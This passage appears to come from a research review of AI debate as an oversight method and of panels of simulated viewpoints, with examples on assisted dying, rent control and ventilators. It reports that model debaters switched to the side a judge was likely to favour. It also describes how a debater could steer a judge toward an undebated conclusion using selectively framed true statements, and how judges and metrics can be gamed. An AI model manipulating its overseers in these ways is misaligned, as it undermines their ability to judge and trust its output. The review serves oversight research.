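The models were mostly neutral when answering questions but much less neutral when judging. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when a model compared two texts than when it answered directly, and 35 to 75 points lower after a debate. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Llama model, which became more neutral after debates about ambiguous sentences.

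The answerers were neutral partly because of the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues didn't offer GPT-4o a neutral option, it often chose a side. The judges' decisiveness is also less of a fault than it seems. Their instructions were to compare qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and a judge can prefer one essay on live music to another without deciding which kind of music is more enjoyable. But if developers use the verdicts as rewards, the model still learns to argue for the side that wins, whatever the reason for the judge's choice.

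The debaters had little influence on how often the judge took a side. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, and the smallest Llama model in 62% to 65%, regardless of which model was debating. This suggests that replacing the judge would change the results more than improving the debaters would.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied the debaters' own opinions. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, five times each, and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They kept 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let it choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge.

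When the models were given a description of the judge, they often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour. Without one, they rarely switched. One would expect this from a debater trying to win, but it is a problem if the judge is supposed to learn something. Irving and colleagues' original rules let debaters choose their own answers. If both expect the judge to oppose assisted dying, both may argue against it, and the judge will hear no case for it.

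In the debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective rather than to play the part of the person described. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe.

A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared most of the debaters' beliefs, as models with similar training might. Debaters would then win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if they argued no better. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, even when the debaters, their sides and their speaking order changed, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a large part. In a second test, GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and it rated the ones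 that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. This is consistent with better arguments losing because the judge disagreed with their conclusions.

### Steering with true statements

A debater can influence a judge without lying. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is safe, and the one arguing that it is unsafe is also trying to get the judge to blame the maintenance crew. It can select true evidence of damage that points to poor maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about the crew that nobody debated.

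*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses this example to explain a gap in the theory of debate. Protocols reward a debater for winning and may punish it for inaccurate statements. Many different sets of accurate statements can win the same debate, so the debater can choose which statements to make, how to frame them and how to order them. It can use these choices to pursue another aim without losing more often.

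Holland and colleagues proved that this can happen in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. A debater can slant each statement so slightly that its opponent can't challenge it, and over many rounds the slants together can convey a great deal about the hidden subject. The theorem measures how much information reaches the judge, and doesn't show that the judge comes to believe something false. Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, in which the opponent can challenge a run of statements that all lean the same way. This requires more checking by the judge and assumes that people can judge what the unslanted statements would have been.

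On a question of value, a debater's choice of wording and examples can decide the verdict. A debater can accurately describe assisted dying as ending a patient's suffering or as ending a patient's life. It can open with a woman who died at home as she had wished, or with a man whose children were impatient to sell his house. An opponent can supply what was left out, but only if it thinks to do so and has room. An inspector's report can confirm a verdict about whether a bridge is safe, but there is no similar way to confirm that a judge who heard about the woman first gave her case the proper weight.

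### Measuring success without an answer key

Some measures of debate don't require anyone to know the right verdict in advance, though each has limits.

Calibration is how well a judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A judge who is 80% sure scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, and lower is better. Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies. High confidence can still be a useful sign that a judge is right. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident.

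Measuring a judge's calibration still requires someone to eventually find out whether the judge was right. In a debate about assisted dying, it could apply to a forecast of how many people would use a new law, but not to whether the law is just. Calibration is also easy to game. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but their stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which verdicts to trust.

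A judge is stable if the verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of speaking. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, when debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. But a judge who ignores the arguments will also be perfectly stable, so a developer who selected judges for stability alone would end up with stubborn ones. The 85% agreement in that experiment is probably a sign of prejudice. It would be better to also change something that should matter, for instance by removing one side's best argument, and check that the verdict sometimes changes.

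Coverage is the share of relevant considerations that the debate addresses. A developer could ask supporters and opponents of assisted dying to list what matters to them, then count how many items the debaters raised and answered. Debaters could game this count by giving every item one empty sentence. They could also make one consideration look like several. Five arguments about pressure on elderly patients may all rest on the same survey, and a judge who counts them separately will give the survey too much weight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post, identifies the problem of combining correlated evidence as a reason debate may fail on tasks that are hard to supervise.

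Acceptance measures whether people on each side think the debate was fair. A developer could ask supporters and opponents whether the debaters argued their case as they would have, and report the lower of the two approval rates, so that high approval from one side couldn't make up for low approval from the other. Vague verdicts and flattery would both do well on this measure, and models already choose their side to suit the judge. Another reason for caution is that the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in wrong answers.

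Judges' verdicts can also be compared with human opinion. Radharapu and colleagues compared them with people's answers to the same questions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, measured in bits, 1 for distributions with no overlap. If people split 60 to 40 and the judge always picks the majority side, the divergence is about 0.24. If the judge always declares a tie, which counts as half a vote for each side, it is only 0.007. The more decisive judges did match people less closely. However, because the researchers had picked questions on which people were fairly evenly divided, a judge could score well by declaring a tie every time, without reading anything. Even a perfect match would show only that the judge had reproduced current opinion, including any mistakes in it.

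### Why scoring the debater still requires a true answer

Another approach is to measure whether honesty pays for the debater, instead of whether the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call their version the agent score difference:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If p⊤ is 0.8 and p⊥ is 0.6, the difference log p⊤ − log p⊥ is about 0.29. A positive difference means that an AI does better by telling the truth.

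The agent score difference corrects a flaw in judge accuracy as a measure. A judge who believes whatever an AI says will be highly accurate if the AI happens to be truthful, even though there is no oversight at all. The agent score difference for this judge is zero, because the judge believes the lie as fully as the truth (log 1 − log 1 = 0). Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, and debate scored higher than the other methods, including consultancy.

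The measure still needs an answer key, because someone has to know which answer is true before assigning one AI to defend it and another to defend the false one. For assisted dying, a researcher could calculate the difference between the scores for arguing in favour and against. This would show which side the method favours, but not whether that side deserves it. Even a difference of zero wouldn't prove the method fair, since one side may have the better arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that a method may do well on their benchmark only because the subject has known answers.

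### Restricting debate to questions people can judge

UK AISI's sketch of a safety case based on debate avoids this problem by leaving out questions that involve value judgements. It covers a system that does AI research inside a company, partly because UK AISI expects people to have fewer systematic biases about that work than about moral or emotional subjects. The safety case still assumes that human judgement is reliable. Developers could test this assumption with trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where they know the answers, and by checking whether judges show known biases in other subjects. UK AISI acknowledges that good results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and that people may have biases nobody has thought to look for.

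Another possibility is to let the debaters identify the questions that people can't judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a rule for debates in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark a small share, ε, of the questions that could be put to the human judge, and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. Alice can win only if her argument survives these changes. If ε is 1%, she can't rely on a prejudice that affects 1% of questions or fewer, because Bob can change all the affected answers. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to that many errors.

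It is unclear which questions the 1% is a share of. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask strange ones, and most of those could fall within the remaining 1%. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, also asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which sets the limit by what is practical instead of what is safe. More time and expertise would help less with assisted dying, because people would probably still disagree even if their opinions were better informed.

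The discussion of the safety case also produced a more general proposal, to have debaters argue about whether people's judgement can be trusted on the question at all. Someone who knows only Newton's physics can't say what happens near the speed of light, but can say that nobody has tested Newton's laws there. A debater could likewise argue that a question lies beyond anything on which human judgement has been tested, and that claim is easier to judge than the question itself. The system would then decline to answer. The drawback is that people would lose some of what the AI could tell them, and competitors who accepted its answers anyway might pull ahead.

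People may judge even AI research badly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research is full of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Three of the safety case's four authors helped write this later paper. If the paper is right, excluding value judgements removes only some of the questions that people judge badly. For instance, whether a set of experiments is enough to call a system safe depends on both the evidence and how much risk is acceptable.

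Debate could be restricted to the factual parts of a question. On assisted dying, for example, debaters could argue about how often patients in countries where it is legal report feeling pressured, and a judge could check their claims against surveys. The judge would rule only on how common the pressure is, and people would decide for themselves how much it matters. Someone would still have to choose which facts to debate, and a list with three questions about pressure and none about pain would favour opponents of assisted dying even if the AI answered all three correctly.

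## How a debate is filled with simulated viewpoints

Suppose rents in a city are rising, and the council must choose between rent control, looser zoning to allow more homes, and public housing paid for by a new tax. Two copies of one model debate rent control. One argues that it protects tenants, and the other that it discourages building. Neither mentions that lodgers without a lease would get no protection. The copy arguing against rent control would strengthen its case by raising this, but it may overlook the same things as the other copy because they are the same model.

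One remedy is to replace the two debaters with a panel of simulated viewpoints, which are models instructed or trained to speak as members of a group or as people who hold a particular position. For example, a model playing a lodger might mention the missing lease.

Models tend to repeat the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people with essays by five companies' models on 195 questions from a New York Times debate series. Among the people, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, meaning no other writer in the debate made substantially the same one. When Kim and colleagues took one typical argument from each model, only 3.4% were unique. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and relaxing about the rest. Of the nine human writers, one discussed religious purification and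 another discussed how standards differ between cultures. The newspaper invited the writers and probably chose them to disagree, so a random group of people might repeat one another more.

Asking for variety helps more with common arguments than with rare ones. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model produced about half of the arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by just one. They also produced many arguments that none of the people had made.

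*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that the model also produces, from validity, the share of the model's viewpoints that people also hold. If residents raise ten considerations about housing and a panel raises eight, six of them the same, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%. Both figures depend on who drew up the residents' list. Low validity matters less for argument surfacing, which uses simulated viewpoints to find arguments without claiming to know how many people hold them, because a point that no resident made may still be a good one. Low validity matters more for population simulation, which uses simulated viewpoints to estimate what a real population thinks.

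Building a panel of simulated viewpoints takes four steps: choosing the viewpoints, giving each one its content, setting the rules and deciding what the debate should produce. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library for setting up many kinds of panels. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, which stages debates on medical dilemmas. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps officials compare policies. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates parties negotiating a coalition government in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

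| System | Viewpoints | Content | Rules | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | Often US citizens of a chosen ideology or background | Prompts made from election-survey records | Alone, in a chain, in pairs or in a network | A summary or a revised text |
| ADEPT | Ethical theories and people with a role in the decision | Written profiles | Opening statement, rebuttal, secret ballot | A vote with reasons |
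| KITA AI | Groups affected by a policy | Prompts combining a background with a value system | Formal objections and replies | Reports under several value systems |
| Digital Pantheon | Political parties | Further training and manifesto passages | Four rounds led by a broker | A joint agreement |

### Choosing the viewpoints

The council could fill its panel by demographic group (a young renter and a retired homeowner), by ideology (a socialist and a libertarian), by stake in the decision (a tenant and a landlord) or by ethical theory (a utilitarian and a Kantian). The choice affects what the panelists argue about. The tenant and the landlord will probably argue about who pays, while the utilitarian and the Kantian may argue about whether the council has a right to override a private contract.

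Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later steps can't recover a viewpoint missing from the panel. In KITA AI, users can choose the panel's members themselves or let a language model propose them. The second option brings back the original problem, because if the model's list omits lodgers, a panel drawn from that list will have no lodger.

Viewpoints can also go missing by accident. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, put the same three housing options to seven simulated evaluators who were meant to cover six values, including security and creativity. One evaluator's profile gave two values equal weight and the program kept whichever came first, so no evaluator prioritised creativity, although three of the seven prioritised security.

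Zohny examined how a panel's membership affects its vote. Two panels of six debated how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Four members sat on both panels, while a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist on the second. Both panels voted 4–2 to rank patients by their chance of survival and break ties with a weighted lottery, but three of the four shared members changed their votes. In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist, who judges policies by their results, voted to let hospitals move a ventilator from a worsening patient to another. In the second, both voted for the lottery, while the virtue ethicist switched from it to a rule against moving ventilators. Each panel debated only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

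*AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) used more runs and found that a panel's membership made little difference to average results. Panels of eight simulated residents criticised and scored plans for a public transport network, and a planning model then revised the plans. Some panels had too many affluent older people, for example, and others had too many people who depended on buses. None of the differences in average cost or service were statistically significant, although ten runs of each kind of panel could miss a moderate effect. Membership may have mattered less than in the ventilator debates because these panels could influence a planner but could not choose between principles.

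### Giving each viewpoint its content

The simplest method is a persona prompt, which tells a model whom to simulate. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions to seven models, with prompts ranging from no persona to a 150-word life story. On most models, one sentence giving an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, produced most of the increase in the variety of opinions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location made opinions less varied on three of the seven models. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives, without a persona, had almost no effect. Yao measured how much the opinions differed in meaning, but not whether the kinds of people being simulated actually hold them.

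Basing personas on records of real people ties them to data from outside the model. Plurals picks a respondent from the American National Election Studies survey and turns that person's background and political views into a prompt. It picks respondents in proportion to their survey weights, so a large panel should roughly match the national population. But the survey covers only US citizens, so a housing panel drawn from it would have no immigrant tenants without citizenship. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) bases its personas on answers to a South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) groups the survey answers of citizens' assembly members into five clusters per topic and makes a persona from each.

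A model told only that it is a tenant will probably favour rent control. A persona based on a survey record might be a tenant who favours new housing because she has spent two years looking for a bigger flat. A model that retrieves documents from a tenants' union will probably repeat the union's position.

Digital Pantheon combines retrieved documents with further training, because Van Mulders and colleagues considered ordinary models too neutral and agreeable to represent a party. From the passages of each manifesto, they generated questions a citizen might ask, each with an answer in the party's voice and a rejected answer that was neutral or argued from an opposing ideology. For each party, they trained a copy of Google's Gemma 3 first on the party's answers, then on the pairs, to make the party's answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. During the negotiation, each model also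 received up to five relevant manifesto passages before each turn. The researchers did not compare these models with ones that had only a persona prompt, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

The underlying model can matter as much as the prompt. When Sela used one small model for every role in the housing debate, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With a different small model for each evaluator, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing 12 and looser zoning 3, and 5 were ties. Sela concludes that using different models reduces artificial consensus. But it may also add disagreements unrelated to the viewpoints. In a second scenario, about child welfare, the three evaluators who prioritised security behaved very differently from one another, although they differed mainly in the model. If a panel split on housing policy, a council couldn't tell whether the split came from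 the evaluators' values or from how different companies had trained the models.

### Setting the rules

In Plurals, models can answer alone, take turns in a chain, debate in pairs or form a network in which the designer decides which models read each other's answers. If everyone on the housing panel reads the lodger's statement before replying, the lodger will have more influence than a single vote would give them. Yao found that models answering alone, answering follow-up questions and talking in groups of five produced largely different opinions, so combining these arrangements produced more opinions than using any one of them.

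In KITA AI, an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a side that doesn't answer an objection concedes it. If the landlord objects that rent control discourages repairs and the tenant doesn't reply, the objection stands, even if there is a good answer to it. The number of rounds therefore matters, because an objection made in the last round might get no reply.

The choice of broker can also affect the result. In Belgium, a politician called a formateur leads coalition talks, and Digital Pantheon uses a model in this role to draft an agreement and revise it over four rounds. In early tests, an ordinary model favoured the moderate parties, even when it was given each party's voting power. Van Mulders and colleagues replaced it with the model trained to represent the largest party, N-VA, and instructed it to act as a neutral broker. They then scored each party's influence by how many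 of its manifesto promises survived and how intact they were. N-VA came first in all three simulations, with an average of 40.0% of the influence, against 31.8% and 28.2% for its partners. Using N-VA's own model as the broker may have contributed to that lead.

In Cho and Wu's experiment, the rules about revision had a larger effect than who sat on the panels. On the smaller of the two networks, a version without criticism or revision chose a plan with an operating cost of 312 units, in which 99% of journeys needed no transfer. When panels could criticise the plan and the planning model could revise it, the typical cost fell to between 129 and 142 units, and the share of journeys without a transfer fell to between 77% and 80%. Some of the difference may come from the planning model's own search for better routes, which the version without criticism also left out.

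Designers must also decide whether panel members may change their positions after hearing one another. In early trials, Sela showed evaluators one another's criticisms and asked them to reconsider. The evaluators often switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. In the final version, evaluators read the debate but not one another's assessments.

### Producing an output

Designers can get a joint statement from almost any panel if the rules are strict enough. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), only 6% of debates between simulated stakeholders reached full agreement after three open rounds. When later rounds merged the stakeholders' requested changes into one proposal that they could only accept or reject, 78 of 82 debates (95.1%) reached full agreement. A council that saw only the final vote might wrongly believe that its tenants and landlords had settled their differences.

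Weighting evaluators' votes by how well they stay in role can change which option wins. Sela's evaluators ranked three housing options, giving two points to the first and one to the second. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value, and Sela multiplied the evaluator's points by that score. This changed the winner in 19 of 35 runs. For example, if only first choices counted, and three evaluators with scores of 0.6 chose rent control while two with scores of 0.95 chose looser zoning, rent control would win 3 to 2 before weighting and lose 1.8 to 1.9 after it. In the experiment, the evaluators who favoured looser zoning happened to run on models that were better at staying in role. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results.

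*OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person argues about a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates. The system keeps the debate as a graph in which each argument supports or attacks another and has a starting strength between 0 and 1. The policy itself starts at 0.5. DF-QuAD, one of several formulas the system offers for updating these strengths, combines the strengths of two supporters into s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) and those of two attackers into a in the same way. The policy's strength then becomes 0.5 + 0.5(s − a).

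Suppose rent control has one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one objection of strength 0.6. Its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the landlord persona adds an objection of strength 0.5, the combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and rent control's strength falls back to 0.5. The user can see which argument changed the result. But the models playing the personas set the starting strengths of their own arguments, and if the landlord makes the same objection in two forms, it may count twice.

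KITA AI produces a separate report for each value system the user selects, such as a philosophical tradition or the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. It treats disagreement as a result worth reporting. On housing, a utilitarian report might favour looser zoning to house the most people, while a rights-based report might favour protecting existing tenants. These reports are useful to a council that will make its own decision, but their differing conclusions don't provide a single verdict for training a model.

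### What the evaluations measured

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether simulated focus groups help a model write for a real audience. In one experiment, ten simulated conservatives described what they would want from a solar panel company, and a moderator turned their answers into a product idea. In 88% of comparisons, real conservatives preferred ideas produced this way to ones GPT-4o wrote directly. In earlier trials, the model on its own had relied on political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran, while the simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical features.

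In two other experiments, simulated liberals criticised a draft and a model revised it. Real liberals preferred the revised version in 69% of comparisons about charter schools and 66% of those about homeless shelters. Each of the three experiments had only 20 participants. The two experiments with liberals also didn't test criticism from a model without a persona, so the revised versions may have been better just because they were second drafts. Appealing to an audience is also a poor test for oversight, because a housing plan can appeal to tenants and still be bad for them.

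The other three tests of Plurals checked whether its parts worked as intended. Personas with full survey profiles gave more varied answers than personas with only an ideology in 95% of comparisons using GPT-4o and all of those using Claude Sonnet. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this result almost true by definition. When models debated under instructions to favour either rational or emotional arguments, people correctly identified the instruction 89% of the time. Moderators told to refuse only tasks that conflicted with a particular value correctly decided whether to refuse 91% of the time.

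Digital Pantheon compared its simulated agreements with the one the same three parties signed in 2019. Van Mulders and colleagues ran three simulations covering 22 policy areas and had another model check every simulated provision. It found that 9.9% of the provisions fully matched the real agreement and 35.9% partly matched it, for a total of 45.8%. It also judged that 28.9% of the provisions did not come from a manifesto. Many of these were made-up details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. Provisions that came from a manifesto were more likely to match the real agreement.

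The 45.8% measures validity but not how much of the real agreement the simulations missed. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the share of manifesto promises that would have matched without negotiation. Gemma 3 came out years after the agreement, so its training data may have included the text. No person checked a sample of the other model's judgements.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no results for KITA AI, but they describe a test that would help detect memorisation. The system replays a past policy debate using only web pages from before the decision, then changes the starting facts and checks whether the proposals change to suit them. A model that had only memorised what happened would do badly when the facts changed.

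### What oversight would need

The developers intended these systems for advice, teaching and research, not for supervising a more capable AI. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also warn officials not to treat KITA AI's output as a public consultation.

Zohny's ventilator debates show what can go wrong when no persona stands to gain by looking for faults. Several personas voted for the lottery because they believed it would prevent hospitals from taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. The legal adviser described the rule as allowing withdrawal only when treatment was futile. The rule as written doesn't mention withdrawal, and in Zohny's account of the debates nobody points this out. Zohny did find that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately.

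To use a panel for oversight, developers would have to add three things: an incentive to expose faults, a judge, and a reward that depends on the verdict. Suppose a highly capable AI drafts the council's housing plan. The simulated lodger, tenant and landlord each look for faults in it. The judge, a person or weaker model outside the panel, decides whether each objection is right. A critic gains if the judge upholds its objection and loses if the judge rejects it, which discourages critics from flooding the judge with weak complaints. The AI that wrote the plan loses what the critic gains, and gains what the critic loses, so each objection is a two-player zero-sum contest, however many critics there are. Elasky and colleagues tested part of this arrangement but did not reward the critic for winning.

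Rewarding a simulated viewpoint for winning makes it hard to keep the viewpoint representative. A simulated lodger trained to win will learn to make whatever objections the judge accepts, whether or not real lodgers care about them. The debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* similarly chose sides to suit the judge. Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding only objections the judge can check, such as that the plan doesn't protect people without leases. The council would then decide how serious each fault is.

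The judge may also be biased, and Carro and colleagues cite work suggesting that a more diverse jury may reduce the harm. The results of the COVID-19 experiment make it uncertain whether giving model judges personas would add that diversity.

If one model writes the plan and plays all of its critics, the critics may all overlook the lodgers. Critics from several developers would probably notice more, since Kim and colleagues' five models together found more of the human arguments than any one model alone. But even together they missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made.

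## How well simulated viewpoints match the groups they stand for

A simulated tenant is useful in a debate about rents only if it raises the points real tenants would. It can misrepresent them in four ways, and a simulation that avoids one error can still make another.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose five tenants and five homeowners rate rent control from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and four simulations predict their ratings.

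| | Tenants | Average | Homeowners | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 7 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Too little variety | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong averages | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong gap between groups | 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 6 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong reasons | 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 7 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 4 |

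The simulation with too little variety gets both groups' averages exactly right but makes the members of each group too alike. It includes no one like the tenant who rated rent control at 3, perhaps because she has spent two years looking for a bigger flat. The simulation with wrong averages keeps the variety within each group and the gap between them, but every rating is two points too low, so tenants look neutral. The simulation with the wrong gap keeps the variety within each group and the average of 5 across all ten people, but makes tenants and homeowners look half as far apart as they are.

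A simulation can reproduce every rating a group gives and still get the reasons wrong. For example, real tenants may support rent control because they fear having to move their children to another school, while the simulated tenants complain about greedy landlords. A survey that collected only ratings would not show this difference.

A single measure of similarity also may not show which error a simulation makes. Researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which for two equal-sized sets of ratings is the average distance the ratings in one set must move to match the other. This distance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 2 points for the flattened tenants. It is also 2 points for the tenants with the wrong average, because each of their ratings has to move by 2 points.

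### Success at reproducing survey answers

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to simulate Americans who had taken part in election surveys. They turned each person's record into a short first-person description, with facts such as race, age, party and church attendance, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person had voted. Across three presidential elections, the simulated vote for the Republican candidate was within one to six percentage points of the real one. The simulated vote matched the real person's vote in 85% to 89% of cases. The third election, in 2020, took place after GPT-3's training data ended.

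Much of this success came from knowing each person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but only 53% in 2020 for independents who leaned towards neither party, about the same as guessing between two candidates. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

In another test, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe supporters of a party. Readers thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, so they could not tell the two apart. But they correctly guessed the writer's own party from 60.1% of the human lists and only 52.8% of GPT-3's. A simulation can therefore pass as human while expressing less of its group's point of view.

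A third test dealt with the gaps between groups. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and asked it to predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers went together in the human and GPT-3 data, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the human and GPT-3 values differed by less than 0.03.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) later tried longer personal histories in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They had models invent about 40,000 life stories by answering open-ended interview questions, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. They matched the stories to survey respondents by characteristics such as age, education and party. The surveys asked what Democrats and Republicans thought of each other, which is a harder test than asking for their own opinions, because a model may know only each party's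 reputation.

The long histories brought simulated answers closer to real ones than a simple list of demographic facts did. With one model, Mistral-Small, the distance fell from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans. In a separate experiment, rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. But the simulated Democrats and Republicans were still too friendly toward each other. With the long histories, their ratings of the same party differed by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, compared with about 1.6 points for real Democrats and Republicans.

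Kang and colleagues also tested a method in which GPT-4o reasoned about each person from notes by simulated experts. In a survey on whether the other party would subvert democracy, this method gave a gap of 0.460, almost the same as the 0.445 among people. Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the spread of the answers, was 3.6 for the simulation and 1.9 for people. Dividing each gap by its d gives a spread of about 0.13 for the simulation and 0.24 for people. GPT-4o therefore nearly matched the gap but produced only about half the spread, much like the flattened simulation in the table.

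Simulations have also reproduced some less obvious patterns. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used language models to repeat three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. When judging negligence, the models, like people, gave more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits, although legal textbooks teach the opposite. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. This is more encouraging for argument surfacing, which needs only the factors, than for population simulation.

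How closely simulated answers match real ones varies widely by topic. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), one method ranked personal-care products almost as consistently as people do when surveyed twice. In a European survey, adding a country's name to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52, which still leaves a large error. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of simulating survey respondents with GPT-5.4, a newer model, and both still produced answers that differed meaningfully from people's.

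### Missing variety and outsiders' views

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. Without a persona, every model was further from the opinions of the whole population than any of the 60 groups was. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's opinions. The improvement was about the same for most groups, so the groups a model had matched poorly were still matched less well than the others.

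The model text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates. A researcher who checked only the majority view could conclude that the model represented Democrats well, even though it gave almost no weight to the views of Democrats who disagreed with the majority.

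Poll questions do not show whether a model has the right reasons. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studied this using written answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then asked four models to speak as members of each group, and tested whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own or to the outsiders' imitations.

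The researchers counted a model as misportraying a group when its answers were closer to those of outsiders than to those of members. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per question for each group. Asked what life is like for a member of the group, models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were closer to outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The researchers found no misportrayal on more constrained tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive.

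In one example, GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, and it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. This is how a sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes a blind person's politics. A reader who recorded only whether the answer favoured immigration would miss the error.

Wang and colleagues also found flattening in all four models, on nearly every measure. They sorted the written answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described others ignoring their pronouns. Real participants described more complicated situations. One participant, for example, used both "he" and "they".

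Simple remedies helped only partly. Prompting the model with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but the effect was weaker for White participants. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

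### Why models make these errors

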